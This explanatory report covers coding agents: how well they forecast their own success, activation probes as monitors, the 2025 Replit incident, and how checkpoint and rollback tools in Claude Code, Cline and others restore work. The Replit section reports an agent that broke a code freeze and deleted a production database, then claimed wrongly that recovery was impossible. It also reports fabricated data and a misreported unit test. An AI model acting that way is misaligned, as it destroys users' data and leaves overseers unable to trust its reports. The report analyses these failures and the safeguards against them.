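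Faulty grading could make agents look more overconfident than they are, because it can mark correct solutions as wrong. Rabanser and colleagues saw this in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, and the agents were noticeably better calibrated on the other 26 than on the full set. But faulty grading is unlikely to explain the results on SWE-bench Pro, because for Gemini's average estimate of 77 per cent to be right, the tests would have had to wrongly reject about 55 of every 100 patches.

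All three models now have successors. The closest results for later models come from other tasks and are less uniform. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models estimated their chance of solving a task in a command-line terminal from its description alone, and all were overconfident. On the easier of two benchmarks, estimates exceeded success rates by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, a large model, and by 38 for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the models lowered their estimates, but by less than their success rates fell, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

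*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tests question answering rather than coding. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 per cent confidence but was right about 82 per cent of the time. The confidence of Anthropic's Fable 5 nearly matched its accuracy when the evidence was easy to find, but was slightly too high when the evidence was buried in other material.

Rabanser and colleagues measured calibration and ranking in 15 models released over two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by asking each agent for its confidence after it had finished. Calibration had improved noticeably. Ranking had improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Neither benchmark consists of programming tasks, but the result suggests that better calibration does not guarantee better ranking.

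Forecasts that don't rely on a model's own statement can fail too. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied 499 runs in which an agent had to find the files that a bug report concerned. Replaying runs from intermediate points showed that uncertainty about the outcome depended mainly on the task rather than on individual steps. But the paper's forecast from the start of a run had an AUROC of 0.481 on projects it had not been fitted to, which is no better than guessing.

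### Reading success from activations

A model's activations might contain information about success that its stated confidence leaves out. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla tested this in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), using three small open models on 200 tasks in Bash (a command language), 1,014 SQL database queries and 971 short Python problems. The agents had up to ten turns per task.

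One of their two methods is a probe that averages the activations at the end of each action over the run, reduces the result to 64 numbers and predicts success from them. The other measures how far the activations move between stages of the work, such as from reasoning to action, and predicts success from 28 features of that movement. The researchers compared these with two methods based on token probabilities. One averages the probabilities over the run, and the other, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, uses 48 features of how they vary from step to step. They tested every method on runs that were not used to train it.

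| AUROC | Average token probability | Patterns in token probabilities | Movement of activations | Probe on activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B, Bash | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B, SQL | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B, Python | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B, Bash | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B, SQL | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
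| DeepSeek 6.7B, Bash | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, SQL | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B, Python | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

An activation method has the highest AUROC in each of the nine rows. The probe, the stronger of the two activation methods, beats both comparison methods in eight rows, and the movement of activations beats both in five.

The Python results for DeepSeek show why calibration error needs a second measure. After rescaling, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.002, but its AUROC was 0.520, barely better than guessing. The probe had a larger calibration error, 0.040, but was much better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

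These AUROCs are higher than those of Kaddour and colleagues, but this doesn't show that activations are more informative than stated confidence. Mammen and colleagues did not ask their models for a probability, and their tasks are much shorter than those in SWE-bench Pro. They also trained their probe on hundreds of runs with known outcomes, while Kaddour and colleagues only prompted their estimators. The probe may have partly learned which kinds of task are hard, and the study did not test whether a probe trained on one kind of task works on another. Mammen and colleagues propose the probe as a live monitor that needs very little compute, but their predictions used complete runs. A developer also needs access to the activations, which Grotov and Malykh note is unavailable for the closed models that most capable agents use.

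Lin and colleagues point out in their survey that a live monitor also couldn't calculate a run's chance of success from the probabilities of its single steps alone, even if those were perfectly calibrated. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.25 for the run. But if both steps depend on the same guess about the code being right, they succeed or fail together, so the run succeeds half the time. If the steps need opposite guesses to be right, the run never succeeds.

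Lin and colleagues also tracked the confidence four models stated during real agent runs of up to 50 steps. Stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Pooling estimates from all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in the runs, so they recommend measuring calibration separately at each stage.

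## The deleted Replit database and the rollback that worked

Confidence scores can help a developer decide whether to accept an agent's work. After an agent deletes data, the developer needs to know what is gone and whether a saved copy exists. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin asked Replit's agent for this information after it had deleted a database of business contacts. The agent said he could not restore the data, but a rollback restored it.

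Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. He was trying out Replit, a website where people build and publish applications by telling an agent what they want, a practice known as vibe coding. Replit provides the agent, editor, database and hosting. Its advertising features people with no coding skills, who are unlikely to search a database log when something goes wrong.

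### From the code freeze to the recovery

The public evidence is mainly Lemkin's posts on X, his screenshots of the agent's replies and a few statements from Replit. As The Stack pointed out, Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. It is therefore unclear what task the agent was working on when it deleted the data.

According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin posted praise on 12 July for a prototype he had built in a few hours. By 17 July, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and wrote that he wasn't even angry about it. The next day, he complained that the agent was covering up bugs with made-up data and reports, and misreporting a unit test.

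Before the deletion, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code. The Tom's Hardware article *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes an instruction that ruled out further changes "without explicit permission". According to a Fast Company article excerpted in the blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin then returned to the project and found all the records gone.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post of 20 July, reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. He wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which holds an application's live data, and called this unacceptable. The size of the loss is less certain. The usual figures, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, appeared in the agent's reply to Lemkin. SaaStr's own account, *Replit's new release address most of the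 challenges we hit vibe coding*, repeats them.

In another post, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he added. He resumed work on 19 July. On 20 July he wrote that nobody could enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. He reported that the agent broke a new freeze seconds after he posted this.

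Accounts differ on some details. The Register dates the post about the rollback to 19 July and LatestLY to 18 July, perhaps because of time zones. SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes during the freeze. The Register gives the same number, but from a video in which Lemkin also described a database of 4,000 invented people, so those warnings may have been about fake data.

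Accounts of the recovery also conflict. TechSpot's *Vibe coding dream turns to nightmare as Replit deletes developer's database* reports that Replit "allegedly" had no built-in way to undo the deletion, while Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually. Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery, but the engineer Vanlightly writes that Lemkin performed the rollback himself, against the agent's advice. Lemkin's post supports the claim that a rollback worked but does not make clear who started it. TechSpot's version is the least plausible because, according to Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, a rollback also reverted database changes.

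### What went wrong before and after the deletion

The agent could delete live records because it had write access to the database that held them. Replit later acknowledged, in an announcement quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur, that it had given each application a single database for both development and live customer data. SaaStr's team had not realised this.

The code freeze left that permission in place. It was an instruction in the agent's prompt, which can make a command less likely but cannot stop the surrounding software from running it. A read-only database account would have rejected the command whatever the model wrote. Replit has since added Plan Mode, in which the agent can discuss a project but not change its code. This is closer to a real freeze, although it ends when the user switches back to normal mode. SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

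The false report about recovery was a separate failure. SaaStr's own account suggests that it happened because the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks. SaaStr wrote that the agent had "lied", but a lie would require the agent to have had information that a rollback was possible. Replit gave the agent access to the documentation about two weeks after the deletion, according to the product changes listed in Replit's *August 1, 2025* (2025).

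In a post on Replit's forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complained that the agent still treated development and production as one database after Replit had separated them. The user had documented the separation for the agent in every way they could think of. This is a single complaint, but it shows why developers should not assume that an agent will describe a system correctly just because it has access to the documentation.

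Lemkin could have checked the agent's report against Replit's list of saved states. Two months before the deletion, Replit (2025) had announced previews of checkpoints and a feature called time travel. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), a post for Replit's database supplier Neon, described a timeline of checkpoints that each covered both code and data. A user could open an earlier version as a working application, connected to a temporary copy of the database, without changing the current version. If Lemkin had opened a checkpoint from before the deletion and found his contacts there, he would have known the data still existed.

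Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's report if he had known then what he had since learned. But a challenge in the chat would only have produced more text from the same model, whereas the timeline doesn't depend on the agent's answer. When the forum user challenged the agent, it began its reply with "You're absolutely right", and it might have agreed just as readily with a user who was mistaken.

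### The explanation that the agent "panicked"

Lemkin asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" According to Tom's Hardware, the agent said yes and listed the instructions it had broken. At his request, it rated the severity of its actions at 95 out of 100. When he asked for reasons, it wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Fortune reports that the agent linked the panic to database queries that returned nothing. SaaStr's account gives the same explanation for the deletion, with "panicked" in quotation marks.

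Replit can check parts of this explanation against its logs, which should show whether some queries returned no rows, whether the deletion followed, and which command caused it. But no log entry could confirm that the agent panicked.

The agent wrote the explanation after the deletion, so the explanation cannot have contributed to the deletion. Reasoning that a model writes before an action might influence that action. To answer Lemkin, the model generated new text from a conversation that contained his instructions, its own earlier output and his accusation. It could have composed a plausible confession from these alone. One could test this by giving the same conversation to another model, which had not deleted anything, and asking it why it had deleted the database. If it also wrote that it had panicked, the original answer would be little evidence of what caused the deletion.

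Lemkin's question also contained much of the answer, including the missing permission and the freeze. The forum user asked a similarly leading question, whether the agent would consider its confusion a bug, and then cited its agreement as confirmation. People often say they "panicked" when they apologise for a rash mistake. A reader commenting below the Tom's Hardware article suggested that the model was drawing on such excuses in its training text. That is a guess, but it would explain why the agent used the word even if it did not panic.

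The agent's other statements are another reason for caution. It wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although Lemkin had been building the application for about nine days. The contact data may have taken longer to collect, so the claim could be partly true. The agent also said that recovery was impossible, which was wrong.

The empty query results may still have played a part. For example, the model might have taken them to mean that the tables were broken or held nothing worth keeping, and tried to rebuild them. If so, showing the agent how many records each table should hold might prevent a repeat, but telling it to stay calm probably would not.

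Replit could find out with the same kind of test as for the colleague's comment in the shipping example. It would restore the project to its state before the deletion and run the agent many times with and without empty query results. The checkpoints Soto describes contain the code, the data and the agent's memory, which is much of what the test needs. But Replit did not have to wait for the result, because removing the agent's write access protects live data whatever the cause.

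### Separate databases

Replit has since removed that access. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent works on a development database and cannot modify the production database. It can read live data from a read-only copy. The agent's session and the published application both use the name `DATABASE_URL` for their database connection, but it refers to a different database in each.

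The separation applies to databases that Replit manages. If a team has stored the connection details of an outside database in its project, the application may use that database instead. The agent might then have write access to live data again, depending on what those details permit.

An agent's changes can also reach production when a user publishes an update, because Replit applies structural changes in the development database, such as a deleted column, to the production database. Before doing so, it flags changes that could remove data, offers a test on a copy of production and waits for the user's approval. Renaming a column is risky because Replit drops the old column's data unless the user confirms that the column was renamed.

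### What each kind of restore brings back

In July 2025, a Replit application had only one database, so a checkpoint rollback could restore live data. Today a rollback restores only the development database, so it would not recover Lemkin's live contacts. Replit provides two other methods for restoring the production database.

| Method | What it restores | Available restore points | What happens to later changes |
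|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint rollback | Files, development database and the agent's memory | Any checkpoint the agent created | The rollback removes them from the current version |
| Point-in-time restore | Production database | Any second in the last 7 days by default | The restore replaces them, and users cannot move forward again |
| Daily backup | Production database | One copy per day, kept for 7 to 28 days | Replit's support staff can retrieve them |

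Users can turn off point-in-time restore or shorten its period to as little as six hours. On the more expensive plans, they can extend the period to 28 days. They have to switch on daily backups themselves.

Suppose the online shop from the shipping example runs on Replit, and a faulty update deletes its orders at 14:05 on a Tuesday. The staff notice at 16:30. If they restore the production database to 14:04, the deleted orders return, but every order placed since then disappears. After restoring, they could go back further but not forward to 16:30, so they would need to copy the new orders elsewhere first. Restoring a backup from the previous midnight would also lose Tuesday morning's orders. If the shop had chosen a six-hour restore window and nobody had noticed the deletion until Wednesday, point-in-time restore would no longer reach Tuesday afternoon.

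Neither method of restoring the production database changes the application's code, so the faulty update would still be running and could delete the restored orders again. Replit's instructions for returning code and data to the same moment are to restore the database, roll back to the matching checkpoint and publish again.

The scope of a checkpoint rollback has changed more than once. In July 2025, it included the database. In 2026, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* and *Data recovery*, it excluded the database unless the user selected an extra option. Current rollbacks include the development database again. A developer's memory or a model's training data could easily be out of date, but the confirmation dialog now lists what the rollback will affect, so the developer can check before starting it.

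### How the snapshots work

Frequent snapshots would be slow and expensive if each one were a full copy. *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, explains that Replit avoids this for files by keeping them on virtual disks whose blocks are stored in Google Cloud Storage, so it can copy a project almost instantly. Git records changes to the code, and Replit uses databases it can copy in a similar way to keep the data consistent with the code.

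Neon's databases use a technique called copy-on-write. A new copy, which Neon calls a branch, at first shares all its stored data with the original. Neon stores only later changes to either one separately, so creating a branch takes little time or space. To preview a checkpoint from three days ago, Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database as it was at that moment, connects a temporary server to it and loads the matching code. In a rollback, the branch replaces the current database.

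This is possible because Neon keeps a history of changes as well as the latest state. Neon's *WAL S3 Lakebase storage for the era of agents* describes how the server that executes database commands sends a record of each change to several other machines. The change counts as complete once enough of them have confirmed it, so the history survives even if the first server fails. Ordinary database commands don't erase this history. Even a command that deletes every row only adds new records to it, so the agent's claim to have destroyed all versions of Lemkin's database was unlikely to be true from the start.

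Production databases still run on Neon, while Replit has hosted new development databases itself since December 2025, according to Replit's *Production Databases*. In 2025, Soto said the history typically went back seven days, so Lemkin could have lost his contacts for good if he had believed the agent for long enough. Daily backups can also have gaps, because Neon archives a production database after 24 hours without access and Replit doesn't back it up until someone uses it again. If a user removes an entire production database, Replit's support staff can recover it for seven days, after which Replit deletes it permanently.

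## What Claude Code's checkpoints restore and what they leave changed

Replit could restore Lemkin's contacts because it hosted both his code and his database and kept a history of both. Claude Code normally works on files on a developer's own computer, and its checkpoints cover much less. They cover Claude's edits but not its shell commands. Anthropic noted this limit, but when it introduced checkpoints with version 2.0 of Claude Code, it also told developers they could take on bigger tasks "knowing you can always return to a prior code state", where "always" is too strong.

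### From the prompt to the rewind

Claude Code creates a checkpoint for each prompt. According to Anthropic's guide for programmers, a checkpoint contains copies of only the files that Claude is about to change with the Write, Edit or NotebookEdit tool.

Each checkpoint is tied to a prompt, so a developer can't return to a point between two edits that followed the same prompt. If one prompt leads to forty edits and the thirtieth is wrong, rewinding the code undoes all forty.

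According to Anthropic's documentation as of September 2026, Claude Code keeps the copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session. A developer can close the session, resume it the next day and still rewind. By default, Claude Code deletes the copies about 30 days after the session last saved one. Trying to rewind after that can produce the message "No files were restored".

To go back, the developer types `/rewind`, or presses Esc twice when the input field is empty, and picks a prompt from a list. The menu offers to restore the code, the conversation or both. Restoring the code returns edited files to their earlier content and deletes files that Claude created with its editing tools. Restoring the conversation takes it back to the chosen prompt, which reappears in the input field so the developer can reword it. Two other options only summarise part of the conversation and do not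 change any files.

The options for restoring code appear only if Claude Code has recorded an edit since the chosen prompt. If it has run only shell commands since then, the menu has no option to restore files.

### A rewind in the online shop

Suppose the online shop wants to raise its free-shipping threshold from 50 to 60 euros. The shop also sells through an online marketplace, which stores its own copy of the threshold. At 10:00, the developer asks Claude to make the change everywhere and tidy up old shipping files.

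Claude first runs the tests. It then changes `shipping.py` and `checkout.py` with its editing tool and uses the shell command `rm` to delete `old_rates.csv`, which nobody had ever added to Git. A subagent, a second agent that Claude starts for part of a task, updates the customer information in `faq.md`. Finally, Claude uses a connected tool to change the threshold on the marketplace. At 10:40, the developer learns that the new threshold should apply only from next month, and restores both code and conversation to the 10:00 prompt.

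| Change | After the rewind | Another way to reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to `shipping.py` and `checkout.py` | Reversed | Git |
| Deletion of `old_rates.csv` by shell command | File still missing | A separate backup, if there is one |
| Subagent's edit to `faq.md` | Normally still there | Git |
| Threshold on the marketplace | Still 60 euros | A new request to the marketplace |

The shop's shipping terms are now inconsistent. A customer with a 55-euro basket pays nothing for shipping on the shop's own site but 4.90 euros on the marketplace, and the FAQ gives the wrong free-shipping threshold for the site.

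Claude Code can restore a file that a shell command has changed if an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation. It restores a subagent's edits only when the subagent is running a skill (a reusable set of instructions) in the foreground, during the developer's own turn.

When rewinding, Claude Code skips symbolic and hard links, which make one file available under several names, and tells the developer how many files it skipped. Before version 2.1.216, a rewind wrote and deleted files through these links, so it could alter a file in another folder.

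Shell commands and subagents are common. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share, about 69 per cent of which came from Claude Code. Of 2 million tool calls across all agents, about 46 per cent were shell commands and 16 per cent edited or wrote files with dedicated tools. In 48 per cent of the Claude Code sessions, the agent gave at least one task to a subagent. Many shell commands only list or read files, and some subagents only search, so these figures don't measure the share of changes a rewind would miss.

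A developer who commits the project to Git before a long task can run `git status` after a rewind to find changes that the rewind did not undo. In the example, this would list `faq.md` as changed. It would not show that `old_rates.csv` is missing, because Git never tracked that file. It also would not show the new threshold on the marketplace.

### When the conversation and the files disagree

If the developer restores only the code, Claude's context still contains the edits to `shipping.py` and a message that the threshold is now 60 euros, but the threshold in the file is back to 50. If the developer then asks for a test, Claude might write one for 60 euros and look for a bug when it fails. It might also try to replace a line that no longer exists.

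If a developer restores only the conversation, the files keep the new threshold, but the model's context has no record of the change. Claude might then treat the threshold as the shop's long-standing rule, or as someone else's work that it should leave alone.

A developer may still have good reasons to restore only the code or only the conversation. Suppose Claude spent twenty minutes finding out how the marketplace rounds prices, then wrote clumsy code based on what it found. Restoring only the code keeps the findings in the conversation for a second attempt. If the code is good but the conversation is full of failed ideas, the developer might keep the files and go back to an earlier message. In both cases, telling Claude what has changed and asking it to reread the files should remove most of the confusion.

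Other tools can roll back the files and the conversation together. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that a full rollback in the company's Hermes Agent usually also undoes the last turn of the conversation, so that the context matches the files. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, Gemini CLI restores both and proposes the original tool call again, which the developer can run, modify or ignore.

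Even restoring both the code and the conversation doesn't guarantee that Claude's context matches the actual state. After the rewind to 10:00, the context contains nothing about the deletion, the subagent or the marketplace, although all three changes remain. If the developer continues from there, Claude may act as if `old_rates.csv` still exists. It is safer to note the shell commands, subagent tasks and calls to outside services before rewinding, while they are still in the conversation.

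### Cline's snapshots of the project folder

Cline, another coding agent, saves the whole project instead of selected files. *Checkpoints*, in Cline's 2026 documentation, describes a shadow Git repository that Cline keeps separate from the project's own. After every tool use, including shell commands, Cline commits the project's files to this shadow repository. The snapshots include files that the project's own repository doesn't track.

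If Cline had done the work in the online shop, the test run at the start would have produced a snapshot of the unchanged project. Restoring that snapshot would reverse the edits to `shipping.py` and `checkout.py` and bring back `old_rates.csv`. It should also reverse the change to `faq.md`, because the restore returns files to their saved state no matter which agent edited them. The marketplace would still have the new threshold.

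| | Claude Code | Cline |
|---|---|---|
| What it saves | Files that an editing tool is about to change | All project files |
| Restore points | One per prompt | One per tool use |
| File deleted by shell command | Usually not restored | Restored |
| Edits by the developer | Normally kept, unless they are in a file that Claude also edited | Probably lost if made after the snapshot |
| Main cost | Gaps that the developer must find | Storage, and slower work in large projects |

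The more frequent snapshots let a developer undo the thirtieth of forty edits and keep the first twenty-nine. Cline also has a Compare button that shows what changed at each checkpoint. The snapshots add work after each tool use, and Cline suggests turning checkpoints off if they slow things down in a very large repository.

Restoring a full snapshot can also undo changes the developer wanted to keep. If the developer had corrected a typo in another file at 10:20, returning to the earlier snapshot would probably bring the typo back. Roo Code, whose checkpoints also use a shadow Git repository, warns that a restore overwrites unsaved changes. Hermes Agent partly avoids this problem by recording a fingerprint of each file it writes. If a file's current content no longer matches its fingerprint, a rollback leaves that file unchanged unless the developer asks for a full restore.

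Even a snapshot of a whole folder may omit some files. To limit storage, Nous Research's snapshots by default exclude files larger than 10 MB and skip folders with more than 50,000 files. Developers should check these limits before relying on such snapshots for a large data file.

Cline tells developers that with checkpoints "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". It recommends approving edits and commands automatically, reviewing the final result and restoring an earlier checkpoint if something is wrong. This is reasonable for project files, but a shell command can also send an email or publish a program, and restoring the folder will not undo either.

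### Emails, payments and outside records

The marketplace keeps the shop's threshold on its own servers, so the developer can change it only by sending another request. Setting it back to 50 euros would be a compensating action, a new action that offsets an earlier one. The developer needs the old value to do this, so the agent should record it before making the change.

A compensating action may not reverse what happened in the meantime. Suppose three marketplace customers with baskets between 50 and 60 euros placed orders before the developer noticed the wrong threshold. Each paid 4.90 euros for shipping, so even after correcting the threshold, the shop has to refund them a total of 14.70 euros. These refunds are further compensating actions.

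Some actions cannot be adequately compensated for afterward. A refund can return a customer's money, but if an agent emails someone a confidential price list, a second email cannot make them forget it. The developer's best chance to prevent harm from such actions is before the agent takes them. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves, similarly recommends compensating transactions for changes to outside systems and stricter controls on actions that developers have identified in advance as irreversible.

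Prior approval works only if people read the requests. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-three per cent said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, but 36 per cent often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools without close review. That was the highest share for any of the seven kinds of action in the survey, and a file snapshot is least able to reverse actions of this kind.

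These are reported habits, and the sample does not represent all developers. A quick approval can also be sensible when an action is familiar or harmless. For example, using a connected tool may mean looking up a product on the marketplace or changing its price. But even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

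Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to skip close review when approving four kinds of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and propose that agents preview what an action will change. For the marketplace, a request could show "free shipping from: 50 → 60 euros, effective immediately" instead of only the tool's name. The survey did not test whether such previews lead to better decisions.

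Watching the agent and interrupting it is a weaker safeguard for outside actions, because an interruption can stop the next edit but comes too late for an email the agent has already sent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and the most experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which Anthropic sees as a sign of active monitoring.

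The same study estimated that 0.8 per cent of almost a million tool calls were irreversible. The calls came from software that customers had built on Anthropic's models, not from Claude Code alone. Claude classified the calls, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data.

A low rate per call can still matter in a long run. If irreversible actions were independent and evenly spread, a run of 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of including at least one. But they probably cluster in certain uses, such as customer service, so many programming sessions may have none and some may have several.

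### How often developers roll back

There appear to be no published figures on how often developers use Claude Code's rewind or how often it fails to restore what they wanted. Nous Research turned checkpoints off by default in Hermes Agent partly because "most users never use /rollback", but gives no figures. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026), which describes an agent called OPENDEV, also reports, without data, that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so file operations.

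Baumann and colleagues come closest to measuring how often developers rewind an agent's changes. In the sessions they could match to commits, 59 per cent of the code that agents produced survived into users' commits, and the rest was lost mainly because users chose not to keep it. The share lost to rewinds is unknown, because users may also have deleted code by hand, restored an earlier version with Git or asked the agent to remove it. The data also exclude sessions whose output a developer abandoned entirely, some of which may have ended in a rewind.

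In their survey, Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 whose answers they coded, 34 mentioned ways to limit or undo damage. The researchers did not ask how often developers had used such controls.

Counting error messages would not give a reliable failure rate either, because Anthropic's documentation describes a warning for skipped links but none for files that a shell command or subagent has changed. In the online shop, the rewind could therefore seem to succeed while `old_rates.csv` was still missing. To measure these failures, researchers would need to compare the project before the prompt with the project after the rewind, and check any outside services separately.

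## Research tools that trace an agent's changes to their causes

A checkpoint can restore the old version of a line, but it doesn't show why the agent changed it. In interviews for *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a paper on a programming tool called EvoGraph, one programmer wanted to see which sections of the code came from AI and which prompts had produced them. Asking the agent is unreliable. *Between the Commits* (2026) examines a 21,000-line program that Claude wrote entirely, and reports factual errors in roughly one in four or five of Claude's replies to the user. Several research prototypes instead trace changes using the record of the run or the finished code.

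### What a chronological log leaves out

The log of the shipping repair records that the agent ran the tests, read `shipping.py`, read the test file, edited `shipping.py` and ran the tests again. The edit comes right after the agent read the test file, but that doesn't show whether anything in the file led to it. An agent can use a result twenty steps after getting it, and two consecutive actions may be unrelated.

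Researchers often represent such connections as a graph, in which the nodes are actions, results and files, and an edge between two nodes means one depended on the other. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of this work, does not draw an edge just because one action followed another. It also distinguishes edges that software recorded during the run, such as a command producing a certain output, from those the agent stated and those a person or a model inferred afterwards.

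In these terms, the claim that the colleague's comment caused the edit is an inference. The survey recommends checking such claims by annotation or by replay, for example by running the agent repeatedly with and without the comment, as suggested earlier.

When a log doesn't show what an action relied on, drawing the graph requires an assumption. The weakest assumption in *GRADE* (2026), another proposal for such graphs, is that each step used every earlier step. The shipping edit would then have an edge to each of the three actions before it, and the graph wouldn't show the developer which ones the edit relied on.

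### Recording who or what made an edit

FlightRecorder (Dick, Bliem and colleagues, 2026) is a VS Code extension that uses as little inference as possible. It monitors GitHub Copilot's log while a developer works. When the developer accepts an inline completion (a suggestion at the cursor) or the agent applies an edit, it saves the state of the files as a commit in a background Git repository, along with the time, the type of event and the affected files. It combines edits made in quick succession into one snapshot.

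The display colours each character by the snapshot that introduced it, and hovering over the code shows the details. Snapshots of agent edits also contain a request identifier, which a researcher can match to the prompt in the exported chat.

FlightRecorder does not save the developer's own typing separately, so a correction typed between two agent edits would probably appear in the next snapshot as the agent's work. It also saves an agent's edit before the developer accepts or rejects it, which means a rejection shows up only indirectly, in later snapshots.

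Dick and colleagues tried FlightRecorder with 18 computer science students, who spent 60 minutes on a small Python project with Copilot, eight alone and ten in pairs. They got valid data from 16. The recordings showed that the pairs typed hardly any code and worked almost exclusively through the agent. In one session, the agent worked through the command line for about half an hour instead of using VS Code's edit tool, which left a gap in the record much like the gaps in Claude Code's checkpoints. The study shows that FlightRecorder can collect data for research. Dick and colleagues suggest that reviewers could also use it to find code that the agent rewrote repeatedly, but they did not test this.

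According to *Tracybot* (2026), Git AI and Cursor Blame link a line of code to the agent session that produced it and show a short summary, while PromptTrace links it to a single prompt. Tracybot itself shows the full prompts and responses, and keeps the earlier ones when a later edit changes the same line. For the shipping bug, all of these tools would lead back to the request to fix the failing test, which explains why the agent was working on the file but not why it chose `>=`.

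*TraceCoder* (2026) describes an agent that repairs its code in rounds and records, for each line, which benchmark failures led to changes. For example, a developer might see that the test for 50 euros had failed before the agent added the `=`. The evidence is three case studies, and *TraceCoder* acknowledges that an important line may have no such history if it was right from the start.

### Rebuilding dependencies from a finished log

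Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, try to recover the connections after the run, without changing the agent. Their prototype treats each tool call as an activity and its inputs and outputs as data. From each output, it extracts identifying strings such as file names, paths and web addresses. If one of these strings turns up in the input of a later call, it draws an edge:

e_j → a_i if K(e_j) ∩ refs(c_i) ≠ ∅ and j < i

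Here e_j is a piece of data from step j, K(e_j) is the set of strings that identify it, refs(c_i) is the set of references in the input of call i, and a_i is the activity that call i represents. Because j < i, data can only influence later steps.

In the shipping example, the rule connects the first reading of `shipping.py` to the edit because the file's path appears in both the data returned by the reading and the input of the edit. It does not connect the test file to the edit, because the edit's input contains no reference to the test file.

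AgentTrails also looks for weaker matches, such as shared values or terms. The comment and the new line both contain `>=`, which could produce a candidate edge between them. A language model then reviews the draft graph and proposes changes, and the software accepts only those that refer to existing nodes and are consistent with the order of events. Readers can still tell exact edges, candidates and the model's changes apart in the final graph.

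An exact edge shows only that a later input contained a string from an earlier output. The agent might also have known the path from the prompt, and the edge doesn't show which part of the file mattered. The candidate edge to the comment is even weaker evidence, because `>=` is common in code.

AgentTrails can also merge the graphs of several runs. It groups similar actions by comparing features such as their tools, inputs and outputs, and shows which paths the runs share. Wu, Castelo and colleagues demonstrate this on an analysis of gene data, where the highest-scoring run took a direct path and lower-scoring runs made detours. In a second demonstration, on a physics problem, the graph shows which constants each calculation used.

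Neither demonstration involves programming, and the paper has no user study. The researchers hand-marked 234 correct edges in ten logs. They call their preliminary results promising but don't report how many of these edges AgentTrails finds or how many false edges it adds.

### Reasons from the run and explanations written afterwards

*Beyond the 'Diff'* proposes a framework to counter agentic entropy, the paper's term for a project's drift away from its intended design as an agent makes changes that each look correct on their own. The framework compares the agent's stated reasons with the project's design rules. A team would write the rules in a form software can read, and a layer between the agent and its tools would record the reasons during the run.

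The paper calls the resulting graph a causal reasoning graph, but in the survey's terms, the link between a reason and the action that follows it is only declared.

The framework also checks whether reviewers can reconstruct the main steps in the graph and recognise an action that breaks a rule. If they can no longer do this, the framework counts it as a sign that they are losing their understanding of the project. This is worth measuring, but the paper presents only a design and an invented scenario, and nobody has yet used the graph in a study.

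*Beyond Autocomplete* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes CopilotLens, a tool that explains an agent's code changes only after the agent has finished. It takes the changes from Kilo Code, an open-source agent, and summarises what changed in each file and why it matters. If the developer asks for more, CopilotLens uses AI to compare one change with the rest of the project. It lists "Codebase Influences", the existing functions, classes or documents that probably guided the change, with a link to each. It also describes the coding conventions involved and suggests alternative implementations.

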